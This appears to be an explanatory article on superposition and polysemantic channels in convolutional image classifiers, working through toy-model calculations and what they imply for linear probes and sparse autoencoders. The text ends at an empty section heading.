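# Superposition in convolutional image networks: how features share channels, and what that means for probing

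## Channels, positions and features

Superposition lets a neural network represent more properties of its input than it has numbers to store them in. Each property, such as the presence of fur or of a curved edge, is stored as a pattern across several numbers instead of having its own. The patterns overlap, but the values stay readable as long as few of the properties occur together. The theory borrows from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal that is mostly zeros from few measurements. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces this link. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used the word to describe how an image classifier spread its representation of cars over units that mostly detected dogs.

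That classifier was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image and keeps a separate list of numbers for each place in it. Most visual properties are absent at most places. How much this sparsity helps with packing depends on how the numbers are laid out.

### The block of activations

The output of a convolutional layer is an H×W×C block of numbers, with H rows, W columns and C channels. A late layer of an image classifier might have a 14×14 grid with 512 channels, which makes 196 positions and 100,352 numbers for a single image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes the block as a cube that can be sliced in different directions. A slice at one position gives the position vector h, which contains 512 numbers. A slice along one channel gives a 14×14 map of where and how strongly that channel responds to the image.

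A filter, which is a small array of weights, produces each channel. For a 3×3 filter, the value of channel c at row i and column j is

z_c(i, j) = β_c + Σ K_c(a, b, k) · x_k(i + a, j + b)

where x is the output of the layer below, β_c is a constant, and the sum runs over the nine cells (a, b) of the window and over every channel k of the layer below. If that layer also has 512 channels, the filter holds 4,608 weights. None of them depends on i or j. The same 4,608 weights produce all 196 values of the channel, so a pattern that excites the channel at one position excites it equally at another, at least away from the edges of the image. The layer then usually applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: h_c = max(0, z_c).

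A value's receptive field is the patch of the image that can influence it, and it grows with depth. One 3×3 layer covers 3×3 pixels, and two in a row cover 5×5. Max pooling makes the receptive field grow faster. It keeps only the largest value in each small window, typically 2×2, which halves the height and width of the grid. For example, a 224×224 image passed through thirteen 3×3 layers, with 2×2 pooling after the second, fourth, seventh and tenth, produces a 14×14 grid. Its positions lie 16 pixels apart, but each receptive field is 196 pixels wide, so neighbouring positions share most of their input. "Position" here means a cell of the grid, and a deep cell can carry information from far outside the 16×16 pixels it nominally covers.

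Pooling can also cover the whole grid. Taking the average or maximum of each channel over all 196 positions gives a single vector of 512 numbers, the pooled activation, which doesn't record where things were. Averaging also dilutes large activations that occur at only a few positions. A channel with value 5 at two positions and zero elsewhere has a mean of about 0.05 but a maximum of 5.

Researchers often study what a layer represents by working with single position vectors. *Activation Atlas* (2019), for example, collected activations from a million images and picked one position at random from each. The literature uses the word "neuron" inconsistently. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* it means one channel at one position, so the example layer has 100,352 neurons. Olah and colleagues use it to mean a whole channel, so by their definition the same layer has 512.

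### Why the channels are special axes

A position vector is a point in a space with 512 axes, one per channel. It isn't obvious that the individual axes deserve attention. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains why for word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. If you multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and the next weights by its inverse, the network computes exactly what it did before, but each axis now means something different. There is therefore no reason to inspect any particular axis of a word embedding.

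Rotating the channels before a ReLU and rotating them back afterwards can change the result, because the ReLU acts on each channel separately. Suppose two channels have the values (1, −1). The ReLU alone turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Reordering the channels or multiplying one by a positive number can still be undone after the ReLU without changing the result.

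Elhage and colleagues call axes of this kind a privileged basis, and they list the channels of convolutional networks as an example. A privileged basis encourages features to align with channels but doesn't guarantee that they will. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes experiments with activation functions designed so that their special directions seldom coincide with the ordinary axes, with other influences removed as far as possible. The representations aligned with the special directions, which ties the effect to the activation function itself. In an ordinary network, the normalisation, regularisation and optimiser may each favour directions of their own, so features probably align with channels less cleanly than the ReLU alone would suggest.

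### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, but the definition is not fully settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three options. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would count "cat plus car" as a feature alongside cat and car. The second, a property that humans understand, is too narrow because a network might use something that nobody has named yet. They lean towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that it is slightly circular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow a feature to be a curved surface as well as a direction, but they also require it to predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect on behaviour related to that concept.

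Most of the theory assumes directions. Each feature i has a direction w_i in the space of position vectors and a strength f_i at each position, and the position vector is their sum:

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d

The strengths can be any function of the pixels, but the position vector must be a linear function of the strengths. A channel that detects only fur is the special case in which w_i points along one axis.

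A space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If d is larger than 512, at least some directions must overlap, and a measurement along one of these also picks up part of any active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This error is called interference. Superposition means that the layer has more features than dimensions, along overlapping directions, and that their values can still be recovered. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines recovery precisely. A single decoder, meaning one fixed procedure for turning h back into strengths, must explain at least a share 1 − ε of the variance of every feature in the set, for a tolerance ε chosen beforehand. Without some such condition the claim would be trivial, since any 512-dimensional space contains 2,000 different directions.

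In a convolutional layer, C, the number of channels, is the dimension that matters for superposition. A feature that can occur anywhere has to be readable at every position, using the same directions in the same channels. The block in the example holds 100,352 numbers, but each of its 196 positions has only 512 channels, and a few thousand visual features have to share them.

### Polysemantic channels without packing

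A polysemantic channel responds to several apparently unrelated features. In 2020, Olah and colleagues showed a unit in an image network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a method that Hesse and colleagues used in 2025 to split such channels into channels for single concepts. Polysemantic channels do not prove superposition, and Shi and colleagues use a simple rotation to show why.

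If two channels before the ReLU represent two features, fur in the direction (1, 0) and glass in the direction (0, 1), then channel 1 measures fur and channel 2 measures glass. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) for fur and (−0.71, 0.71) for glass. Fur alone at strength 1 then produces the channel values h = (0.71, 0.71), glass alone produces (−0.71, 0.71), and the two together produce (0, 1.41). Each channel now changes with both features, so both channels are polysemantic. The directions are still perpendicular, so 0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂ recovers the strength of fur exactly and −0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂ recovers the strength of glass, however often the two occur together. There is no superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions.

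A third feature, brick, can have the direction (0, 1), halfway between the other two. Brick at strength 1 then produces a reading of 0.71 for both fur and glass, although neither is present. Brick at strength 1.41 gives exactly the vector that fur and glass gave together, so no procedure can tell the two cases apart from h alone. A procedure can only return the more likely case. If fur and glass hardly ever share a position, that answer is nearly always right, and two channels can represent three features.

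After the rotation and the ReLU, glass alone would come out as (0, 0.71), because the ReLU sets its negative component to zero. Directions without negative entries can be perpendicular only if they share no channel, so in a layer whose channels rest at zero after the ReLU, two features that raise the same channel overlap. Overlap alone does not show that features are packed, because that also depends on how many features there are. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap, and channel 1 responds to both features, but h₁ − 0.75h₂ gives the first feature's strength and 1.25h₂ gives the second's, both without error.

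Polysemanticity is an observation about how channels respond, and superposition is one explanation of it. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network comes from superposition and how much from other causes, such as rotated axes or accidents of training.

### Two senses of "position-specific"

People sometimes call visual features position-specific, and they can mean either of two things that have different consequences.

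A local feature, such as a floppy ear, can occur anywhere in an image but occupies few positions when it does. Suppose one image in ten contains a floppy ear, and the ear covers two of the 196 positions. The activation probability p, the chance that the feature is active, is then 0.1 per image and 0.1 × 2/196, or about 0.001, per position. These values differ by a factor of almost a hundred, so a sparsity figure is ambiguous unless it is labelled as per image or per position.

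A location-bound feature, such as a watermark in the top right corner, always occurs at the same position in the image. If half of the images carry the watermark, its activation probability is 0.5 in that corner and zero everywhere else. The average probability over the grid is about 0.003, which makes the watermark look nearly as rare as the ear. But in that corner, it interferes with any overlapping feature half the time.

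Locality concerns how rarely a feature appears at a given position, and location-binding concerns whether a channel has the same meaning at every position. Shared filters favour the same meaning everywhere, since the formula for z_c has no term for location, but they don't guarantee it. Where a filter reaches past the border of the image, networks commonly fill the missing cells with zeros, and deeper layers can use those zeros as a sign that the border is near. In the thirteen-layer stack above, only the four central positions have receptive fields that lie wholly inside the image. At all other positions the receptive field crosses the border, so a deep channel could in principle respond to fur in the upper half of the image and to something else in the lower half. Gathering position vectors from the whole grid and looking for one direction per feature assumes that this is rare.

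### Dictionaries and probes

Most attempts to read features out of a trained network use one of two tools. One is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a dictionary of directions with many more entries than there are channels (perhaps 4,096 entries for 512 channels) and rebuilds each position vector as a sum of a few of them. Training penalises reconstruction error and the use of many entries at once. The SAE needs no labels, and researchers hope its entries will match the network's own features.

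To build a probe, a researcher starts with a named concept and labelled examples. The probe is usually linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of activations and classifies the concept as present when the sum passes a threshold. The researcher may train it on single position vectors, the full block or pooled activations, and these inputs contain different information.

With both tools, we can't be sure what we are reading, because it is unclear whether trained image networks pack features at each position in this way or whether their polysemantic channels come from something else. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks with artificial data, and said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. If image networks do pack their features, the next question is what to do differently when reading activations: which vector a probe should take as input, what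 kind of decoder it needs, and when a poor score means that the feature is missing.

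## Why features that are rare at each position can share channels

The case for packing comes mostly from a toy model, a network small enough to inspect completely. Elhage and colleagues (2022) chose the model's features themselves, so they knew exactly what the layer had to store, which nobody knows for a trained image network.

### The toy model

The input is a vector x of d feature strengths. A matrix W with m rows and d columns compresses it into m numbers, where m is smaller than d. The same matrix, with rows and columns exchanged, reads the strengths back:

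h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction w_i of feature i, so the vector h is built like a position vector in a convolutional layer with m channels. To compute the reading for feature i, the model takes the dot product of w_i and h, which measures how far h points along w_i. It then adds a constant b_i and applies the ReLU.

Each strength x_i is zero with probability 1 − p. With probability p the feature is active, and its strength is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues call this choice arbitrary and mention exponential and power-law distributions as natural alternatives. Training minimises the loss

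L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

which adds up the squared errors over all inputs and features. The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. In a classifier that has to tell breeds of dog apart, a floppy ear would have a large weight. The loss also counts readings of absent features, so a reading of 0.5 for an ear that isn't there costs as much as a reading of 0 for an ear at strength 0.5.

When the model has two dimensions for five features of different importance, the number it represents depends on p, the probability that a feature is active. At p = 1, it represents only the two most important features, in perpendicular directions. At p = 0.2, it represents four features as two pairs, with opposite directions within each pair. At p = 0.1, it represents all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

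In a larger version, with 20 features and five dimensions, a model without the final ReLU kept the five most important features at every value of p. The model with the ReLU did the same at p = 1 but represented more features as p fell. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones kept their own the longest.

### Feature benefit and interference

Two costs explain this pattern. For a model without the final ReLU, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks and find that the loss behaves like

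L ∼ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i · w_j)²

where ‖w_i‖ is the length of w_i. The left-hand sum is the cost of leaving features out. A feature with no direction has length 0 and costs I_i, while a feature with a direction of length 1 costs nothing. The authors call this saving the feature benefit. The right-hand sum is the cost of interference, which grows with the overlap between directions.

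For two features of importance 1 in a single dimension, this formula gives a loss of 1 if one feature is left out. Storing them as opposites, W = [1, −1], brings the left-hand sum to zero, but the overlap is −1 in both orders, so interference adds 2. Packing both features into the dimension therefore gives a higher loss than leaving one out, as it always does in the linear model.

The ReLU changes the interference term. When exactly one feature is active, at strength 1, the loss is

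Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖w_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(w_i · w_j + b_j)²

For W = [1, −1] and b = 0, the ReLU turns the overlap of −1 into zero, so interference between opposite features causes no error as long as only one of them is active. A small positive overlap is also manageable. If an active feature raises a second feature's reading to 0.1, adding a constant of −0.1 brings it back to zero but also lowers the second feature's true readings by 0.1. The trained models compensated by lengthening the directions slightly.

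Two active features can still distort each other's readings, and no constant prevents that. But if features occur independently, each with probability p, a given pair is active together with probability p², while a feature that the model leaves out causes an error with probability p. The main argument for sharing channels is that making features 10 times rarer reduces the error from leaving one out by a factor of about 10, but reduces the error from collisions by a factor of 100.

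The best arrangement changes abruptly. Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one dimension, varying p and the importance of the second feature relative to the first. The best solution jumped between ignoring the second feature, storing the two as opposites, and giving the second the whole dimension. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1 over one wide range of p and near ½ over another, where pairs of features shared a dimension as opposites. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, repeated several of the experiments and found that the boundaries looked quite different with other activation functions, so their exact location shouldn't be assumed to hold in an image network.

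### Two features in one dimension

For two equally important features with one number to store them in, the costs are short calculations.

If the model leaves out x₂, its best constant reading is the average strength, p/2. The expected squared error is then the variance of x₂. The average of x₂² is p/3, because the square of a uniform number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so the cost is

p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

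If the model stores the features as opposites, with W = [1, −1] and b = 0, then h = x₁ − x₂, and the readings are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When only one feature is active, both readings are exact. When both are active, say at 0.8 and 0.3, the readings are 0.5 and 0. Each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two strengths. The square of the smaller of two uniform numbers averages 1/6, there are two errors, and both features are active with probability p², so the cost is

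p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

Sharing channels gives a lower loss than leaving a feature out when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which is true for every p below 4/7. The loss from leaving a feature out is 1/p − 3/4 times the loss from sharing, which is about 2.6 times at p = 0.3 and about 99 times at p = 0.01.

These two values of p can describe the same visual feature. Elhage and colleagues justify their assumption that features are rare by noting that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog head. If a feature occurs in 30% of images and covers six or seven of the 196 positions in each of them, p is 0.3 per image and about 0.01 per position. Only the per-position value matters for collisions, because they happen within a single position vector. An ear in one corner of an image doesn't collide with a wheel in another corner.

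The difference matters even more for minor features. If one feature has importance 1 and the other has importance r ≤ 1, sharing beats leaving out the minor one when p is below 4r/(2 + 5r). For r = 0.1, that limit is 0.16, so leaving the minor feature out is better at p = 0.3, but sharing is about 18 times better at p = 0.01. Locality can therefore determine whether a layer represents a minor feature at all.

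However, the remark about positions is weaker than the argument needs. "Most positions" only implies that p is below 0.5, and at p = 0.5 sharing is just 1.25 times better. The pressure to share depends on the values of p in real layers, and Elhage and colleagues list estimating those values among their open questions.

The limit also depends on the toy model's assumptions. Shi and colleagues work through the same example with features that are either on or off, and find that sharing is better when p is below 1/2. In their version, the model outputs zero for a feature left without a channel. If it output that feature's average instead, the limit would be 1/3.

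Above the limit, a layer may blend two features instead of dropping one. In a comment published with the toy-model paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case without constants and found a "confused feature" arrangement, in which both directions equal 1/√2. Both readings are then (x₁ + x₂)/2, the average of the two strengths. The expected loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as when the layer drops one feature and reads it as its average. A channel like this would be polysemantic because it would respond to two unrelated features, but it would not show superposition because it would store neither feature separately.

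### Sharing channels that cannot go negative

Two features can be stored as opposite directions only if h can be negative, which the toy model allows because it applies no ReLU to h. In a convolutional layer, the ReLU rules out negative values, so two features can't share one channel as opposites, but they can still share a set of channels if each feature uses a different combination of them.

In a small example, six features share four channels, and each feature switches on a different pair of channels. We name the features after their pairs: {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4}. For simplicity, every feature is either off or at strength 1. The reading for {1,2} is ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), and the other readings follow the same pattern.

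If only {1,2} is active, the channels hold (1, 1, 0, 0), and the reading for {1,2} is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The reading for a feature that shares one of its channels, such as {1,3}, is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The reading for {3,4} is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. A single active feature can always be identified this way, so four channels can carry six features.

If {1,3} and {2,4} are active together at one position, the channels hold (1, 1, 1, 1). Channels 1 and 2 are both on, so {1,2} also appears to be present, as do the other three absent features. No procedure could tell from these values which two features are active, because {1,2} with {3,4} and {1,4} with {2,3} produce the same values. The other 12 combinations of two features are less harmful. For example, {1,2} with {1,3} gives (2, 1, 1, 0). The simple readings falsely report {1,4} and {2,3}, but a more careful procedure could identify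 the active features because no other set of on/off features produces those values.

If the six features occur independently, the chance that two or more of them are active at a given position is

1 − (1 − p)⁶ − 6p(1 − p)⁵

which is about 0.15% at p = 0.01 and 58% at p = 0.3. The same arrangement of channels is nearly always readable in one case and usually ambiguous in the other.

Training can find such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to h in a model with ten features and five hidden channels, and gave the features declining importance. For each value of p, they trained 1,000 models and examined the one with the lowest loss.

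| Activation probability p | Features with a channel of their own | Features sharing channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | none |
| about 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3, in two channels |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5, in three channels |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6, in four channels |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | none | 8, in five channels |
| 0.04 or less | none | 10, each on its own pair of channels |

Five channels form exactly ten pairs, so at the lowest values of p the model used each pair once. The paper notes a weakness of this model, which is that the ReLU on h serves no useful purpose. When constants were allowed in the hidden layer, training made them positive so that the ReLU had no effect. In an image network the ReLU takes part in the computation, so this toy model is a better guide to what channels can hold than to what they will hold after training.

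Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, describe features as overlapping codes of this kind. A feature's code is the set of neurons it switches on, and codes may share neurons as long as no two overlap much. They read the codes from the signs of the weights, without recording activations. They report that the expected structures appear much more often than chance would predict in small trained networks, most of which have a single hidden layer and compute logical formulas. As the formulas grew, the networks ran out of room for codes with little overlap and accuracy broke down, and the networks seemed to have no other method. One of the tasks was a one-dimensional analogue of a vision problem, but none of the networks was an image classifier.

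At realistic sizes, codes need more than two channels. Suppose 512 channels carry 3,000 independent on/off features at p = 0.01, so that about 30 features are active at each position. If every feature has a random pair of channels, the active features switch on about 57 channels. Some 36 absent features will then have both of their channels on by chance, so false features outnumber true ones. With codes of ten channels each, the expected number of false features falls to about one, because all ten channels have to be on by chance. At p = 0.3, about 900 features are active and nearly every channel is on, so almost every absent feature appears to be present. At p = 0.001, pairs are enough, with less than one false feature expected per position. The number of features active together, d × p, therefore matters as well as the rarity of each one.

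### From the toy model to an image network

The most basic assumption in the per-position calculation is that a local feature is active only where it lies. Image networks can violate this. In the thirteen-layer example, an ear near the centre of the image falls within the receptive fields of about 12 × 12 = 144 of the 196 positions. A channel that responded to an ear anywhere in its receptive field would be active at all 144. For an ear that occurs in one image in ten, p would rise from 0.001 to about 0.07. The sparsity argument therefore holds only if channels respond mainly to the middle of their receptive fields, which training can produce but the architecture doesn't require.

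Because receptive fields overlap, feature activations at neighbouring positions are also correlated. This doesn't change the average error from collisions, which is a sum over positions, but it makes the errors cluster. A 3×3 filter in the next layer reads nine position vectors at once, so it can pick up interference from eight neighbours. It can also benefit from a neighbour where only one of two colliding features is active.

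**Features that occur together.** The p² in the loss from sharing assumes that features are independent, and visual features are far from independent. If q is the probability that both features are active at a position, the loss from storing them as opposites is q/3. With p = 0.01 and independent features, q is 0.0001. If a fur feature is active at half of the positions where an ear feature is active, and the two are equally common, q is 0.005 and the advantage of sharing drops from 99 times to about 2. If two features are never active at the same position, q is zero and sharing adds no loss.

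So it matters which features share channels. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that were never active together took opposite directions, while features that were always active together took perpendicular ones where there was room. In one experiment, two sets of ten features shared ten dimensions, and the features within each set always occurred together. The model gave the features within a set nearly perpendicular directions, so the overlap was between the sets. An image layer that worked the same way would give ears and fur separate directions, and ears would overlap with car wheels. When there wasn't enough room, the toy models merged features that occurred together into a single direction for their sum. This merging was complete at p between about 0.25 and 0.5, partial between 0.05 and 0.2, and absent below 0.05.

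Dense features, such as brightness, have a value at every position. If a feature with p = 1 shares a dimension with one at p = 0.01, they are active together with probability 0.01, and storing them as opposites adds 0.0033 to the loss. Leaving out the rare feature adds the same amount to within 1%, so sharing gains nothing. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features in a toy model's pentagon more frequent, the other directions moved away from it. Brightness, contrast and overall colour should therefore take up directions of their own, leaving only the remaining dimensions for other features to share. A dozen such features would take up almost a fifth of the space in an early layer with 64 channels, but only about 2% in a layer with 512.

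Late layers often have 7×7 grids, where each cell stands for 32×32 pixels of a 224-pixel image. An ear, an eye and some fur can all fall in the same cell, so collisions become more likely. Objects also cover much of the grid. If a dog fills 40% of each image it appears in, the probability that a dog feature is active at a given position is 0.4 times the probability that it is active anywhere in the image, at any resolution. The feature is then only 2.5 times rarer per position than per image, compared with 98 times for the floppy ear.

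Late features can be rare for another reason, however. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, a feature specific to one class is active in 0.1% of images, even before accounting for the fact that it may be active at only some positions in each image. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the later layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, had a larger share of polysemantic neurons because high-level features such as floppy ears are rarer than simple edges. This explanation fits, but other things also change with depth, including the number of channels, the size of the grid and the range of things that a feature can mean. The observation therefore gives little support to the per-position argument in particular.

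### Computing with packed features

The toy model only has to reconstruct its input. A layer in an image network also has to build new features from older ones, such as a dog's head from ears and a snout, while those older features interfere with each other.

Elhage and colleagues tested a simple version of this by training a network with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, which could now be negative. Without sharing, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative. At p = 0.3, which is low enough for sharing in the storage examples, every neuron still served a single feature. A few neurons became slightly polysemantic at p = 0.1, more did at p = 0.01, and all were highly polysemantic at p = 0.001. Sparse features can therefore share neurons during a computation too.

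The trained weights contained an uneven form of sharing. One neuron might take in two features with weights 2 and −½ and pass them on with weights ½ and 2. Both features come out at the right size, but only one of them interferes strongly with the other. Another neuron suppresses the affected output when the interference would have been positive, and the ReLU at the output removes the resulting negative error.

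Adler and colleagues describe a more regular method for logical combinations. To detect that features 3 and 6 are both active, the network gives them the same code in the next layer, for example neurons 4 and 10. Each of these neurons computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Other combinations use other codes, which may share some of the same neurons. A code turns on by accident only if other inputs excite all of its neurons, which is again unlikely when few features are active.

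Whether training finds solutions like this depends on the loss, according to work that Shi and colleagues review. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features, and it did better than a network that computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues showed in 2026 that the task had also mixed the features slightly, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Later that year Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained networks on the task without mixing. With squared error, the network computed half of the features and ignored the others. It gave every feature a code of five to seven neurons when they instead used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily. Squared error is enough to produce packing in the storage model, so evidence about storage doesn't automatically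 apply to computation.

A layer's width also limits how much it can compute. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit about networks of fixed depth and precision that can be set up to compute any selection from a certain family of pairwise ANDs. For width m, the number of outputs can grow no faster than m²/log m, because the weights have to specify which function to compute and a layer has only about m² of them. The number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with m. For m = 512, m²/log₂ m is about 29,000. The proof leaves a constant factor open, so this figure is not an estimate for an image network, but it gives no reason to think that a few thousand features would be too many.

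### Other reasons for features to share

A channel may also respond to several features for reasons other than rarity. Shi and colleagues describe a mechanism called incidental polysemanticity, in which random initial weights can push two features towards the same neuron. Noise, or a penalty that favours sparse activity, can then keep them there for the rest of training. Lecomte and colleagues studied this mechanism in 2024 in models with at least as many neurons as features, where features can share a neuron even though each could have had its own.

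Comparing networks trained from different random starts could help separate accidental sharing from packing. If features share a channel by accident, their partners should differ from one network to the next. If the layer packs features that seldom occur together, the groupings should follow the statistics of the images and recur at least partly. Elhage and colleagues found that such statistics strongly influenced which features shared in their toy models. But partners that vary between networks wouldn't rule out packing, because a layer with thousands of rare features has many equally good ways to group them.

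Another account starts from how a layer divides its limited dimensions among features. In 2022 Scherlis and colleagues defined the capacity of feature i as

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum includes i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others has capacity 1, and each of two opposites has capacity ½. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than m. In the example with four channels, each of the six features has capacity 4/(4 + 4) = ½, for a total of 3. The pairs therefore leave part of the available capacity unused.

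Shi and colleagues explain that, in this account, the best way to divide dimensions among features depends on each feature's importance and the shape of its distribution. The relevant measure of shape is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's deviation from its mean, divided by its squared variance. If kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve, features of middling importance should share dimensions. If it is lower, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. For the toy model's features, kurtosis is 4.5 at p = 0.3 and 178 at p = 0.01, and it crosses 3 at p ≈ 0.41. The two theories agree closely for such features.

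The capacity account and a count of how often a feature is active give different predictions for features that are always present but usually weak. Contrast, for example, has a value at every position (p = 1), but that value is often close to zero and occasionally large, so its kurtosis can be high. Such a feature could share channels according to the capacity account, but not according to the count. The proof covers only independent features and a simplified quadratic loss, so it doesn't show which description fits an image network. But it suggests that a feature doesn't need to be strictly zero at most positions to share channels.

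The most direct evidence that interference can help comes from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained the same kind of autoencoder on text instead of artificial features. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. Words that tended to occur together received overlapping directions, and the overlap improved the readings. For example, when "December" was present, it raised the reading for "Christmas", which made that reading more likely to be right.

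The "confused" arrangement shows how this can work. Both features have the direction 1/√2, and both readings equal (x₁ + x₂)/2. This average is a poor estimate of either strength when the features are independent, but it is exact when the two strengths are always equal. In general, if d feature strengths vary in only m independent ways, m dimensions can carry all of them, and a linear readout can recover them without error, however often the features are active.

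The two kinds of sharing can occur in the same architecture. For 12 artificial features with correlations arranged in a circle, Prieto and colleagues found that models with fewer than six dimensions reproduced the circle, so they relied on helpful overlap. Models with six to ten dimensions used opposite pairs and let the ReLU remove the interference. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own. In the models trained on text, related words formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, brought the clusters back at 800. Weight decay favors relying on the correlations because this can require a total squared weight of only m, while storing d separate directions requires about d.

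Image networks are often trained with weight decay, and their features are strongly correlated, so helpful overlap is plausible in them too, though Prieto and colleagues did not test it on images. Helpful overlap would give features that occur together, such as ears, snouts and fur, similar directions, whereas packing by rarity would make features overlap most with those they rarely occur with. A channel that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars fits the second pattern much better, but chance at initialisation could also produce it.

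## What a readout can recover from shared channels

Features that share channels are useful only if the next layer or a researcher's probe can read them. How much a probe recovers depends on which of the layer's activations it receives and what it computes from them. A poor choice of either can make a feature look absent when it is present.

### Four inputs for a probe

For the 14×14×512 layer, a researcher can give a linear probe one of four inputs.

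| Input | Weights | Labels | Location of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel at one position | 1 | one per position | known |
| One position vector | 512 | one per position | known |
| Pooled activation | 512 | one per image | lost |
| Flattened block | 100,352 | one per image | kept, with separate weights for each position |

A single channel is enough to identify a feature only if no other feature uses that channel. In the code that stores six features on pairs of four channels, channel 1 responds to {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}. If these three features are equally common and rarely occur together, a probe that reports {1,2} whenever channel 1 is on will be right about a third of the time. A probe that reads the whole position vector can usually tell which feature is present, because the vector also includes the other three channels.

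A probe on position vectors normally applies the same 512 weights at every position, just as the layer's filters reuse their weights across positions. Each image then supplies 196 training examples, although neighbouring ones are similar. A probe trained on ears in the left half of the grid should also work in the right half if the channels mean the same thing there. But the probe needs a label for each position. If a researcher knows only that an image contains an ear and marks all 196 positions as positive, 194 of the labels are wrong when the ear covers two positions.

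A flattened probe needs only one label per image, but each image gives it only one training example. With 100,352 weights and a constant, it can fit any assignment of labels to as many as 100,353 images, barring coincidences in the activations. A researcher with 10,000 labelled photographs could shuffle the labels and still get a perfect score on the training set. Penalising large weights reduces this overfitting but doesn't give the probe more examples. If half of the photographs contain an ear that covers two positions, a shared probe learns from 10,000 ear positions, while the flattened probe's separate weights for each position are trained on about 51 ears on average. If all the training ears lie on the left, the weights on the right are never trained on an ear, so the probe doesn't learn to detect one there.

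Separate weights for each position help when a feature is tied to a location. A flattened probe can respond to a watermark only when it appears in the top right corner, whereas a shared probe responds to the same pattern anywhere. A compromise is to use one set of 512 channel weights and scale it by a single number at each position, which takes 708 numbers in total.

### Estimating a feature's strength

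Two features stored as opposites in one dimension show what a linear readout loses. The layer holds h = f₁ − f₂, where the strengths f₁ and f₂ are independent and have the same mean μ and variance σ². The best linear estimate of f₁ is

f̂₁ = μ + βh, with β = Cov(f₁, h) / Var(h) = σ² / 2σ² = ½

and the share of the variance of f₁ that it explains is

R² = Cov(f₁, h)² / (Var(f₁) · Var(h)) = σ⁴ / (σ² · 2σ²) = ½

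An R² of 1 means perfect estimates, and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average. The activation probability p doesn't appear in the result, so making the features rarer doesn't raise R². Feature 2 disturbs the estimate whenever it is active, even if feature 1 is absent, so as both become rarer, the signal and the disturbance shrink in proportion.

The readout ReLU(h) errs only when both features are active. With the toy model's strengths, the mean squared error is p²/6 per feature and the variance is p/3 − p²/4. This gives

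R² = 1 − 2p / (4 − 3p)

which is 0.81 at p = 0.3 and 0.995 at p = 0.01. For features that are either on or off, Shi and colleagues derive the same limit of one half for linear readouts and R² = 1 − p/(1 − p) for the ReLU, which is 0.57 and 0.99 at the same two values of p.

The linear limit extends to larger layers. For d independent features with equal variance in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues show that the total squared error of any linear readout is at least (d − m) times the variance of one feature. The average R² is therefore at most m/d, which is 17% for 3,000 features in 512 channels. In the four-channel code, which has six features, the limit is 2/3, and by symmetry the best linear readout reaches it for each feature. Channel 1 alone explains 1/3 of the variance of {1,2}, while the nonlinear readout ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) approaches full recovery as the features become rarer.

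These limits assume that the features are uncorrelated. When features tend to occur together, as in the text experiments of Prieto and colleagues, a linear readout can do better.

### Detecting presence

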